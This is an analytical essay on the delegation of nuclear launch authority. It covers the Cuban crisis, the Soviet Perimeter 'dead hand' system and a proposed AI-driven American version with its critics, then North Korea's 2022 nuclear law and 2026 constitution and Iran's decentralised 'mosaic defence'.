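### Soviet tactical weapons in Cuba

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, along with tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and are meant for battlefield use. The ship that took the last warheads home carried 98 tactical ones, according to the National Security Archive (2013). Eighty were for cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles, 12 were for Luna rockets, and six were bombs for aircraft. Soviet officers in Cuba probably could not have fired the longer-range missiles without codes from Moscow, but they needed no codes to fire the tactical weapons.

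On 8 September, the Defence Ministry drafted an order for General Issa Pliyev, who commanded the Soviet forces in Cuba. It would have let him use tactical nuclear weapons against an American attack if he lost contact with Moscow. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it. At a 1992 conference in Havana, General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the operation, insisted that Malinovsky had given commanders the same authority orally before they left. Other Soviet veterans agreed.

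Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, argues instead that Pliyev never had this authority. He points out that on 26 October Pliyev asked Moscow for permission to prepare the tactical missiles for launch if American troops invaded, and that Moscow refused.

The request is weaker evidence than it looks. Four days earlier, in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, Malinovsky (1962) had ordered Pliyev, code-named Pavlov, to prepare to repel a landing with all his forces except the longer-range missiles and the nuclear warheads. That order would have ended any oral permission, so Pliyev would have had to ask again even if he had once had it.

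Soviet leaders had considered letting Pliyev use the weapons. Late on 22 October, shortly before Kennedy announced that he had discovered the missiles, they met to discuss what to do if the Americans attacked. In the brief notes of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union (1962), the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, raises the option of using tactical nuclear weapons against an airborne assault while holding back the strategic ones. Malinovsky advised waiting, so as not to give the Americans grounds for using nuclear weapons themselves. On 27 October he "categorically" confirmed to Pliyev the ban on using any nuclear weapon without orders from Moscow.

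Recall worked here because the telegrams got through. But an invasion might have begun with air strikes that cut communications, the situation the September draft was written for. The National Security Archive thinks Soviet troops would very probably have used tactical nuclear weapons against a landing. After the ban, they could have done so only under new orders or by disobeying. Kramer notes that disobedience would have needed cooperation all along the chain of command, though no technical lock would have prevented it.

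None of this could deter Washington, because American planners did not know that the tactical warheads were there. Reconnaissance photographs showed a Luna launcher by 25 October, but the planners doubted that it had nuclear warheads. They also mistook the cruise missiles for conventional coastal defences, although Soviet forces could have used them to destroy the American base at Guantanamo. McNamara was shocked to learn of the tactical weapons in 1992. Any delegation therefore made an invasion more dangerous without making it less attractive to Kennedy.

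Khrushchev partly recognised the mistake. At the same meeting he told his colleagues that they had wanted to intimidate the United States but had not wanted a war, and he regretted that they had not published their treaty with Cuba. The Soviet government had planned to reveal the missiles at the end of October, but Kennedy announced them first. American planners did assume that the longer-range missiles had warheads. If Soviet nuclear weapons in Cuba made Kennedy more cautious, the longer-range missiles, which Moscow controlled directly, were probably the reason.

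The Soviet government at first planned to leave its tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba and train Cubans to use them. Anastas Mikoyan, the deputy prime minister whom Khrushchev had sent to negotiate with Fidel Castro, came to think this was too dangerous. Castro had ordered Cuban gunners to shoot at low-flying American aircraft, and had told his representative at the United Nations that Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. Mikoyan told Castro that an unpublished Soviet law forbade the transfer, though he had most likely invented the law. The warheads left Cuba on 1 December.

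### The submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines were also on their way to Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. The Maritime Executive quotes Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of them, as recalling that an admiral told the captains they could fire it if an attack holed the hull underwater, if gunfire holed it on the surface, or if Moscow ordered it. The admiral also suggested that they use the nuclear weapons first and work out what to do afterwards. If Ketov remembered correctly, the captains had wider authority than the September draft would have given Pliyev, because they could fire if the hull was holed even if they could still reach Moscow.

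American ships were hunting the submarines and dropping practice depth charges to signal them to surface. The crews endured extreme temperatures and equipment failures, according to the National Security Archive (2012). On the night of 27 October, B-59 had to surface to charge its batteries. Aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above its tower, shone searchlights and fired more than 300 shells past it.

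Ketov gave his account of what followed in a 2012 interview, which the National Security Archive (2022) describes. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and told his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer was blocking the narrow stairway down from the tower. Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was still up there and saw that the Americans were signalling. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

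The evidence for this is thin. Ketov was on another submarine. Savitsky died without giving a public account, and Arkhipov, in his one known public talk on the incident, said only that a captain might have dived and assumed he was at war. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on B-59, also recalled that Savitsky nearly used the torpedo. But in his version, published in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002), Savitsky calmed down after talking to Arkhipov and the political officer, and only then decided to surface. In Ketov's version, the submarine was already on the surface.

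The witnesses disagree about the sequence of events, but both say that Savitsky, the captain, was frightened, called for a nuclear weapon, and changed his mind after speaking to a colleague. If that is right, the Americans nearly set off a nuclear attack with signals they thought were harmless. A trigger tied to physical damage might have been safer than relying on Savitsky's impression, because the shells missed.

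### Always and never

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the conflict behind these decisions the "always/never" dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they order their use, and never to go off otherwise. If leaders keep tight control, perhaps by locking each weapon with a code that only they have, an enemy might prevent retaliation by killing them. If they let more people use the weapons, retaliation becomes more certain, but unauthorised or mistaken use becomes more likely.

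Suppose a surprise attack has a 50% chance of killing the president and the same chance, independently, of killing each of seven commanders. Retaliation then fails half the time if only the president can order it, but less than 1% of the time if any of the eight can. But if each commander also has a 0.1% chance per crisis of wrongly ordering an attack, delegation adds about 0.7 percentage points to the risk of war in every crisis, even if no surprise attack ever comes.

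British prime ministers ease this trade-off with letters of last resort. On taking office, each prime minister writes one to the commander of every submarine that carries nuclear missiles. The commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. According to public accounts, the prime minister may instruct the commander to retaliate, hold back, use their own judgement or place themselves under an ally's command. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

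A submarine hidden in the ocean can wait for hours or days, which gives its commander time to check whether Britain still exists, reportedly in part by finding out whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. Savitsky's submarine was being pursued and had almost no time. The letters therefore keep retaliation possible with less risk of a hasty mistake, although nobody would be left to correct a commander who opened one.

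The British government also publicly acknowledges that the letters exist but keeps their contents secret. An attacker cannot be sure that a letter orders retaliation, but even a small chance of losing its cities may deter it.

Pakistan faces the dilemma with weapons much closer to a possible front line. In 2011 it tested the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres developed to deter a conventional Indian invasion. Pakistani officials insist that the National Command Authority, a body of senior civilians and generals, would keep control of it in wartime. Outside analysts worry that if Indian tanks approached the launchers or cut their communications, Pakistan's leaders might have to give local officers authority to fire or risk losing the missiles unused.

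Pakistan also has reasons to send different messages to different audiences. India may be more cautious if it suspects that a field commander could fire, while other governments worry about theft and accidents and want assurance that none can. Without access to Pakistan's orders, outsiders cannot tell whether it has prepared to delegate in wartime.

### Why the archives reveal more about danger than belief

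Historians can look for signs of danger by comparing orders with the warnings officials gave about them and checking whether the weapons had locks, but the record is incomplete. The captains' draft report to Moscow in December 1962 left out the incident on B-59, and the submariners tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years. Other mistakes may have left no record. People remembering a crisis decades later may also exaggerate how close it came to disaster.

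Evidence of credibility is harder to find because credibility depends on what the other side believed. American files can show that Eisenhower delegated authority, but only Soviet files could show whether Soviet leaders expected his generals to use it. The absence of an attack doesn't prove that the delegation was credible, since Moscow may never have planned one, or the arsenal alone may have deterred it. A record of Soviet officials rejecting a strike on Washington because American generals could still retaliate would be better evidence. In 2022, Russia released more than 30 documents on the Cuban operation, but the Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink* describes them as mainly concerning Soviet planning, equipment and troops.

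The American and Soviet cases would be poor tests of credibility even if every file were open. Both governments tried to hide their arrangements, so if historians found that the enemy ignored those arrangements, they could infer little about how it would have reacted to a public announcement.

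## The Soviet Perimeter system and proposals to copy it

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could order nuclear retaliation after an attack had killed everyone with the authority to order it. Some called it Mertvaya Ruka, or Dead Hand. It relied on machines more than Eisenhower's instructions did, because sensors would help establish that an attack had happened and rockets would transmit the order to retaliate.

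Without such a system, Soviet retaliation depended on very few people. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) describes the arrangement Russia inherited, in which the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase connected to a command network called Kazbek. The missile forces need codes from at least two of the three. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book edited by the Russian arms expert Pavel Podvig, describes a further Soviet safeguard, which prevented anyone from issuing a launch order until the early-warning system had reported a missile attack. To strike first, the supreme commander and the defence minister would both have had to tell officers to enter a false report by hand.

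These rules made it hard for one person to start a nuclear war, but they also meant that a few warheads on Moscow might prevent any retaliation. The danger grew in December 1983, when the United States installed accurate Pershing II missiles in West Germany. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) reports that Soviet planners then expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first explosion. Work on Perimeter's rockets began in 1974, so the Pershings can't have been the original reason for the system, but they made it more urgent.

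### How it was meant to work

Much of the public description comes from two men. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces, helped to build Perimeter, and Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, spent years studying Soviet nuclear command. Thompson, a journalist who spoke to both, describes a sequence like this:

1. In a crisis, a senior official switches the system on. Until then it is mostly dormant.
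2. Sensors that measure ground tremors, radiation and air pressure search for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect one, the system checks its links to the General Staff's war room. If a link still works and no further sign of attack appears for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down, because someone who can order retaliation is presumably alive.
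4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. If the people in the bunker decide to launch, command rockets take off from hardened silos and radio the order to the nuclear forces that have survived.

The rockets carry transmitters instead of warheads. They would broadcast the launch order and the unlocking codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they flew over the missile fields, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews. Submarines and bombers would probably receive the order through relay stations, or directly from the rockets.

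Perimeter was therefore a form of pre-delegation with automatic equipment on either side of a human decision. The leaders gave permission by switching it on. The sensors and the communications check then tested for signs of an attack, a job left in other cases to frightened officers such as Captain Savitsky on the submarine B-59. After the human decision, the rockets reduced the number of people who could refuse to launch. Ryabikhin puts the number of officers on duty at Russia's land-based missile posts at almost 6,000, while a launch through Perimeter would need the agreement of only a handful of people in one bunker. The General Staff could also bypass the officers at those posts without Perimeter by launching land-based missiles remotely, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* explains.

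Whoever was in the bunker might have been a minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer. Yarynich stressed to Thompson that they could launch but did not have to. Thompson suggested that any officer in that position would follow the checklist, and asked what Yarynich himself would do. Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

Nothing in this sequence identifies the attacker. If a missile had destroyed the Kremlin while the system was on, the sensors would have registered the same explosion whether the missile was Chinese or American. The officers might have known from the preceding crisis whom they were fighting, but otherwise a third country could have set Perimeter off, which was also Kahn's worry about a doomsday machine.

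### How automatic it was

Soviet designers also produced a version that needed nobody in the bunker. A leader who received the first signs of an attack would start a countdown, and the command rockets would launch automatically unless an order to stop arrived in time. The leader could cancel the launch if the warning turned out to be false, but retaliation would still go ahead if he had been killed.

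Some commanders wanted a design of this kind. Senior officers feared that human operators might have pangs of conscience, according to Kirkus Reviews' summary of *The Dead Hand*, a 2009 history by the Washington Post reporter David Hoffman. The high command eventually rejected the automatic designs. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* attributes this to the risk that nobody would be able to stop the countdown, and concludes that by all indications the Soviet Union never deployed Perimeter in this form.

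Suppose, for illustration, there is a 1% chance that a technical fault blocks the order to stop. In the automatic version, that fault alone starts a nuclear war. In the version with sensors and a crew, the sensors must also falsely detect an explosion, and the crew must decide to launch. If the chances of those are 1% and 50%, and the failures are independent, the combined risk is one in 20,000. The real risk would be higher because one event, such as an earthquake that shakes the sensors and cuts the cables, can cause several of the failures.

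Former Soviet officials have contradicted each other about which version they built. Several of them spoke in the early 1990s to BDM, a Pentagon contractor. The National Security Archive published BDM's study of Soviet intentions in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009).

| Official | Position | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomey Korobushin | Former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces | The system existed and, once switched on in a crisis, would launch all missiles automatically |
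| Andrian Danilevich | Adviser on doctrine to the chief of the General Staff | The military considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous |
| Vitaly Katayev | Arms adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee | The system was working by the early 1980s but was not completely automatic |
| Viktor Surikov | Deputy director of a missile research institute | Designers produced an automatic version, but Marshal Sergey Akhromeyev rejected it on Korobushin's advice |

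Korobushin's and Surikov's accounts are hard to reconcile, because Korobushin described the system as real and Surikov names him as the man who advised against it. Korobushin may have been describing the sensors and rockets without mentioning the officers between them.

The semi-automatic account seems much more likely. Yarynich, Katayev, Hoffman and Podvig all support it, but their accounts are not independent. Hoffman interviewed Yarynich and used Katayev's papers, and the chapter in Podvig's book relies mainly on Blair, with some details from Yarynich. According to the chapter's notes, almost no public information exists about the Russian command system. Several of the standard accounts may therefore repeat any mistake Yarynich made.

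The Soviet military kept people in the bunker and, as far as we know, was unwilling to let a computer launch a retaliatory strike, even though it was willing to let one report an attack. Ryabikhin recounts that the early-warning satellites were originally meant to have a visual channel, so that an operator could help to assess a possible launch. The chief designers later had it removed, arguing that experts had written and tested the algorithm, whereas an operator had less training and might be affected by emotion.

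### Whether it still exists

In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed in a newspaper interview that Perimeter existed and was on duty. Viktor Yesin, a retired general who had held a senior post in the same forces, later said that it was working and had been improved. Warrior Maven's *This might be Russia's scariest doomsday weapon* notes that Yesin didn't explain either claim.

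The rockets are the best-documented part, because satellites can photograph their bases. Images from August 2022 show a regiment at Yurya apparently receiving new command missiles called Sirena-M, according to *New command missiles deployed* (2022), a post on a website about Russia's nuclear forces. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) still lists the regiment, describes the Sirena-M as a probable backup transmitter for launch codes, and counts three launchers. Since the 1980s the Soviet Union and then Russia have based these rockets on four successive types of missile, so the Russian government evidently still considers them worth the money.

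But the rockets could be in service without the rest of the system. A president could order their launch in the normal way if ordinary communications failed, and *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes that as Perimeter's role by the 1990s. Photographs of launchers cannot show whether the explosion sensors still work or whether officers in a bunker would still receive launch authority. Ryabikhin also mentions rumours that artificial intelligence now runs the central part of the system, but calls them unconfirmed.

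### A system to calm its owners

Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that Perimeter's main purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who saw a doubtful warning on the radar had perhaps ten minutes to decide. If he waited and the attack was real, he might die before he could order retaliation. With Perimeter, he could switch the system on and wait, knowing that the country could still strike back. If the warning came from a flock of geese, nothing would happen. Yarynich added that it is far easier to confirm a nuclear explosion on one's own soil than a missile launch thousands of miles away.

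The argument that Perimeter reduces the pressure to launch on warning holds up. Suppose a leader thinks that starting a nuclear war over a false alarm would be just as bad as failing to retaliate for a real attack. If waiting makes retaliation impossible, he should launch whenever he thinks the warning is more than 50% likely to be real. If Perimeter gives him a 90% chance of retaliating after his death, he should launch only when he is more than 91% sure. Most false alarms, including the one that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983, would presumably not make him that sure.

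However, Perimeter protected the order to launch but not the missiles. Yesin complained that by the time it worked, the first attack would have left few missiles to fire. A leader who feared losing most of his silos would still have had a reason to launch early. The system would have reassured him only if he expected enough submarines and mobile launchers to survive.

Soviet planning also casts some doubt on how much difference Perimeter made. From the 1970s the Soviet Union worked extensively on being able to launch while enemy missiles were still in the air, and it continued after Perimeter entered service. Russia's 2024 published policy, which Kristensen and colleagues reproduce, still lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies as a possible reason to use nuclear weapons. Perimeter let leaders wait for an explosion, but nobody outside Russia knows of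 a crisis in which they switched it on and waited.

### What secrecy did to its value as a threat

Soviet officials told neither Washington nor their own diplomats about the system. George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of the 1980s, told Thompson that he had never heard of it. Yuli Kvitsinsky, the chief Soviet arms negotiator when it was built, had not heard of it either. Blair and Yarynich began to publish descriptions in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

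Keeping Perimeter secret was a serious mistake if it was supposed to deter an American strike on Moscow, but not if it was supposed to calm Soviet leaders, since only they had to know about it. The secrecy therefore fits the account that Yarynich and Zheleznyakov gave, but doesn't prove it, because the Soviet military kept most things secret and also feared that the Americans would work out how to disable the system. Both men were also looking back after more than twenty years, and might prefer to remember a doomsday device as a safety measure. Even on their account, the secrecy had a drawback, because Perimeter could not reassure Soviet generals who had not heard of it.

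From 1961 to 1990, the United States kept an aircraft in the air at all times with a crew who could order a nuclear launch if the command posts on the ground were destroyed. This operation, known as Looking Glass, served much the same purpose as Perimeter but relied more on people and less on machines, and the United States told the Soviet Union about it. So a state does not need to automate retaliation to advertise that it will still happen if its leaders are killed.

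Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, believe that Perimeter eventually influenced the United States. They say that after Washington learned of the system, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target Soviet leaders directly. If so, this would be valuable evidence that such a device can change a rival's plans. But they do not say when the change happened or how they know that Perimeter caused it, and Thompson found no evidence that senior Reagan administration officials knew about the system.

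In summer 2025 President Donald Trump gave Russia ten days to end its war in Ukraine. Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, mocked the ultimatum, and Trump told him to watch his words. Medvedev then used Perimeter's nickname as a threat, advising Trump to remember "how dangerous a dead hand can be", as translated in NV's *ISW exposes Russia's calculated use of Medvedev's nuclear rhetoric*. Trump answered that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "appropriate regions" in case the remarks were more than words, according to Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025). Meduza's *Kremlin spokesman says everyone should be extremely cautious with nuclear rhetoric* (2025) reports that the Kremlin then called for caution and reminded reporters that Vladimir Putin decides foreign policy.

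Lavikainen (2025), in *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, thought the American reply was useful for deterring Russian nuclear coercion. The exchange is a poor test of Perimeter's credibility, since Medvedev doesn't control Perimeter and was trading insults online. The threat also had little to do with the dispute. Trump had given Russia an ultimatum over Ukraine, and nobody had proposed a nuclear attack on Moscow, so a system that acts only after nuclear explosions on Russian soil gave him no reason to withdraw it.

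### The proposal for an American dead hand

*America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) argued that the United States might need an automated system of its own because warning times were shrinking. Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. The paper quotes an estimate of six minutes for hypersonic cruise missiles, which fly at five times the speed of sound or more. Some stealthy cruise missiles might not be detected until too late. Before the missiles arrive, the country has to detect the attack, the president has to choose a response, and the order has to reach the forces. If an enemy thought the United States could not do all this in time, it might be tempted to attack.

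They consider three remedies that would keep the decision with the president:

- The United States could make sure that more of its weapons survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on trucks and trains. It would have to change a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years, and to accept that many Americans, perhaps including the president, would die before it responded.
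- It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Lowther and McGiffin call this contrary to American values.
- It could place missiles close to its rivals so that they had equally little time, and hope that shared fear would lead to an arms control treaty. This fails if one nuclear power refuses to take part.

Their fourth option is artificial intelligence. The president would issue a standing order that sets the response to each kind of attack in advance. Software would then detect an attack, select the response approved for it, and order that response.

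Lowther and McGiffin are more cautious than their title. They write that the failures of AI are "numerous", and that a program cannot practise nuclear war against itself as one did with the board game Go. They accept that AI might relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree". They mainly want to persuade readers that replacing old missiles with new ones will not solve the problem of time, and say that choosing between the options matters less to them.

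### What critics answered

Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, put the idea to the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who later studied automated nuclear threats with Schwartz. One of Horowitz's objections was automation bias, the tendency of people to trust information from machines. In one experiment, pilots said beforehand that they would not believe an engine-fire alarm without other evidence. In a simulator they believed it anyway, and afterwards remembered evidence that had not been there. An officer is therefore less of a safeguard if he accepts whatever the computer reports, and a fully automatic system would have no officer to doubt it.

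Horowitz also pointed out that developers normally train such software on large sets of real examples, and no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another. The program would have to learn from simulations. AI has improved enormously since 2019, but developers would still have no real attack to check the simulations against.

His main argument was that the United States doesn't need the speed, because it has weapons that would survive a first strike and can always retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin had already pointed out that a second strike means the country has suffered a first. That is true, but a machine that launched within six minutes would not stop the missiles already on their way. It could save American lives by destroying enemy weapons that had not yet been fired, or by deterring the attack. Deterrence requires an enemy to expect retaliation, which could come from submarines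 hours later as well as from silos within minutes.

A short warning time endangers the president more than the submarines. But Looking Glass and the British letters of last resort already addressed that danger by relying on people who were likely to survive, and Lowther and McGiffin do not show why a computer would be better than those people.

Their system would also lack the feature of Perimeter that its builders defended most strongly, the requirement to wait for a nuclear explosion. By their own description, it would instead assess the incoming threat and choose the response. Yarynich argued that waiting for explosions protects against false warnings, and an American system that responded to the warning itself would give up that protection.

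### Why a guaranteed second strike does not help a doubtful first one

Perimeter assumed that leaders would want to retaliate, and dealt with the possibility that they might be unable to. Suppose an attacker thinks its strike has an 80% chance of killing the leaders. It expects leaders who survive to retaliate 90% of the time, and officers in the bunker to retaliate 70% of the time if the leaders are dead. Without Perimeter, the chance of retaliation is 18%. With Perimeter it is 74%, so an attacker that knew about the system would have a much stronger reason not to strike.

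Suppose a government threatens to bomb a rival's data centres if an AI project goes too far, but everyone thinks there is only a 10% chance that its leaders would do it. A copy of Perimeter would not change that figure. No nuclear weapon has exploded on the government's territory and its leaders can still reach their forces, so authority would never pass to the bunker.

To make the threat more believable, the designers would have to replace the explosion sensors with some measure of the rival's progress and remove the check on whether the leaders are still there. The response would then go ahead even while the leaders were alive and perhaps wanted to stop it. The closest Soviet design was the countdown that would end in a launch unless someone cancelled it, which the high command judged too dangerous even as a response to a suspected nuclear attack.

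## Publicly declared delegation in North Korea and Iran

North Korea and Iran announced their arrangements for delegated retaliation, while Washington and Moscow kept most of theirs secret. Since 2022, North Korean law has required a nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's nuclear command. Iran has said since 2005 that its local commanders could go on fighting without orders from the capital. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and outsiders could then observe how Iran's forces responded.

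### The North Korean law of 2022

On 8 September 2022, North Korea's parliament passed a law on how the country would use its nuclear weapons. It gives the leader, Kim Jong Un, "monolithic command" over them. Under the law, if an enemy attack puts the command system in danger, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. Davenport (2022) reported in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* that the automatic-launch clause was new.

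The clause is a response to two South Korean plans: Kill Chain, to destroy North Korean missiles before they take off, and Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, to strike the North's leaders. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, so both plans rely on conventional ones, which may be why the North Korean trigger is so much broader than that of Perimeter, the Soviet system. Perimeter required nuclear explosions and dead communication links, whereas a single conventional missile could put North Korea's command system "in danger". So could an air raid on another target that accidentally cut a cable the command system relied on. The same law also lets Kim strike first if he judges that an attack is coming.

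It is unclear what "automatically" means in practice. *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly*, an analysis from 38 North, a website about North Korea, sets out five ways Kim could arrange for others to launch the weapons.

| Arrangement | What happens if Kim cannot give orders | Drawback for Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Units carry out an order he prepared in advance | The plan is rigid, and enemies have a strong reason to kill him before the order goes out |
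| Succession | A named successor decides | The successor may become a rival, or may choose not to retaliate |
| Delegation of details | Commanders can act only if he has already ordered a strike | He may give the order too late, or too early |
| Pre-delegation | Commanders may launch under stated conditions | They may misjudge the situation, and he looks replaceable |
| Hybrid | Commanders control short-range weapons only | A few elite units could still make a mistake |

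The website's analysts think the law comes closest to the automatic arrangement. They imagine a recorded order that Kim would send to his commanders when he feared an attack was about to remove him. That would be a standing order rather than an automatic response, since officers would still have to fire the missiles.

Others read the clause differently. APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, by a South Korean defence analyst, compares it with Perimeter, predicts that North Korea will try to build something similar in the long run, and warns that it may be a mistake to read the clause as delegation. In The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, the nuclear weapons expert Ankit Panda suggests the wording might mean that a senior official would authorise strikes if Kim died. The law does create a "command organization", whose members Kim appoints, to help him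 make decisions and carry them out. But the law requires a strike without giving anyone the right to decide against one, so the first two readings seem closer to the text than Panda's.

### What the 2026 constitution added

North Korea's constitution has openly allowed delegation since parliament revised it in March 2026. The old text made Kim commander of all the armed forces without mentioning nuclear weapons. The new Article 89 gives him command of the nuclear forces and adds that he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces to the state nuclear command organization". The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026), the source of this translation, describes the clause as North Korea's first mention of delegating nuclear command.

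When South Korea released the text in early May, several news outlets and even specialists confused it with the 2022 law. Davenport had already quoted the "automatically and immediately" clause in October 2022, and Article 89 does not provide for any automatic response. Yet Fox News quoted the clause as an "updated provision". The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* called it a revised article of the nuclear law, and quoted the historian Andrei Lankov as saying that it was now in the constitution.

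The mistake may have come from accounts of a South Korean intelligence briefing that discussed both documents. Bulin makes it in the headline of *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* but correctly attributes the automatic strike to the nuclear law further down.

The 2022 law orders a strike, while Article 89 lets Kim authorize others to decide on one. Confusing the two also distorts the timing. Lankov called the killing of Iran's leaders "the wake-up call" for Pyongyang, but the automatic clause was already more than three years old when Khamenei died.

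According to 38 North's *Quick Take*, Article 89 most likely publicises plans that already existed, and the revised constitution probably combines amendments from several sessions since 2021. Khamenei's death could instead have prompted the article, since North Korea's parliament revised the constitution about three weeks after he died.

Kim was slow to publicize Article 89, which is surprising if he meant it to deter anyone. According to *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026), North Korea had kept its constitution offline since March 2024, and foreigners first read the new text because Seoul had obtained a copy. *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) reports that Pyongyang did not post it until November. By contrast, North Korea's state news agency had published the 2022 law immediately, in English. The official text of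 the constitution confirmed that delegation is optional, according to *朝鮮首次公佈新憲法，承認存在朝韓兩個國家* (Sputnik, 2026).

### Whether Kim would delegate

Kim has a military reason to delegate some launch authority. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) estimates that he has 60 to 100 nuclear weapons and can make enough material for another 7 to 18 each year. North Korea has also been developing short-range missiles for the battlefield, and in February 2026 it presented 50 new launchers for 600-millimetre nuclear-capable rockets. Robert Kelly, a political scientist at Pusan National University, argues that these could be unusable in a war that isolated Pyongyang unless front-line commanders had authority to fire them. The Institute for the Study of War points out that mobile launchers hidden in remote areas are harder to destroy but may also lose contact with the leader.

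Kim's political interests, however, weigh against delegation. He replaces his senior generals far more often than his father and grandfather did, which suggests that he doesn't trust them. A general who could start a nuclear war would be a dangerous rival, and by appointing one, Kim would signal to North Koreans that somebody else was fit to make the decision. The rest of the new constitution strengthens his hold on power. He can veto laws and dismiss members of parliament, and parliament can no longer remove him, so it would be odd if he meant to give up his most important power in the same document.

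Kim could keep full control in peacetime and delegate only in a crisis, but he might wait too long. Khamenei died in the opening phase of the war, and Kim could not count on having more time.

An order prepared in advance probably suits Kim better, because his officers would only have to obey it, not use their judgement. But they might not obey it once he is dead. In *What Everyone is Missing About North Korea’s Reunification Strategy*, Lee (2026) draws on his service in the North Korean special forces and youth league before he escaped, and writes that the men around Kim "are not true believers — they are calculators". An officer who refuses to fire while Kim is alive can expect punishment, but after Kim's death there may be nobody to punish the officer, and firing would bring retaliation on the officer's own country. Lee wants Washington and Seoul to encourage such thinking by telling North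 Korean officials that they need not share Kim's fate.

A fully automatic system would not depend on those officers. Lee thinks outsiders cannot know whether North Korea has one, and he regards the declaration as a threat meant to paralyse its enemies. (He is among the specialists who place the automatic clause in the constitution.)

If Kim himself doubts that the order would work, the clause could make him more likely to fire early. In the earlier Perimeter example, a leader with a 90% chance of retaliating after his death had to be 91% sure that a warning was real before launching. If the chance was only 30%, the threshold fell to 59%. 38 North likewise warns that a leader with an unreliable automatic order may feel pressure to use his weapons before he loses them.

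### Iran's mosaic defence

Iran's arrangement is older and concerns conventional weapons. The Soufan Center's *Iran's 'Mosaic Defense' Strategy* (2026) traces it to 2005, when the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the elite branch of Iran's armed forces, announced what it called a mosaic defence. Iranian officers had watched American campaigns in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Balkans and seen that highly centralised governments could lose a war within weeks once American strikes hit their leaders.

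The Guards therefore divided themselves into 31 commands. According to RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*, each province has its own headquarters and chain of command, and its commander can make decisions when cut off from Tehran. The Soufan Center adds that each unit has its own intelligence and weapons stockpile. The arrangement combines pre-delegation with standing orders, because commanders have the authority to act and general instructions on what to do.

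The defence specialist Farzin Nadimi told RFE/RL that its purpose is to help provincial forces and local volunteers resist an invading army. A provincial commander is well placed to do that because he knows the ground and can see whether enemy soldiers have arrived. But firing missiles at other countries requires knowing which governments are taking part in the war and which strikes might bring in others, and an officer who has lost contact with his capital is in a poor position to judge either.

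### Retaliation after the leader's death

American and Israeli strikes that began on the morning of 28 February 2026 killed Khamenei, Guards head Mohammad Pakpour and several other commanders. Killing the supreme leader did not prevent retaliation. Iran started firing at the United Arab Emirates almost immediately, and within hours it had also attacked Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait. Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* gives reported totals of 137 missiles and 209 drones fired at the Emirates on the first day.

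Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, celebrated this on X the next day, writing that bombing the capital had no effect on Iran's ability to fight and that "Decentralized Mosaic Defense enables us to decide when—and how—war will end."

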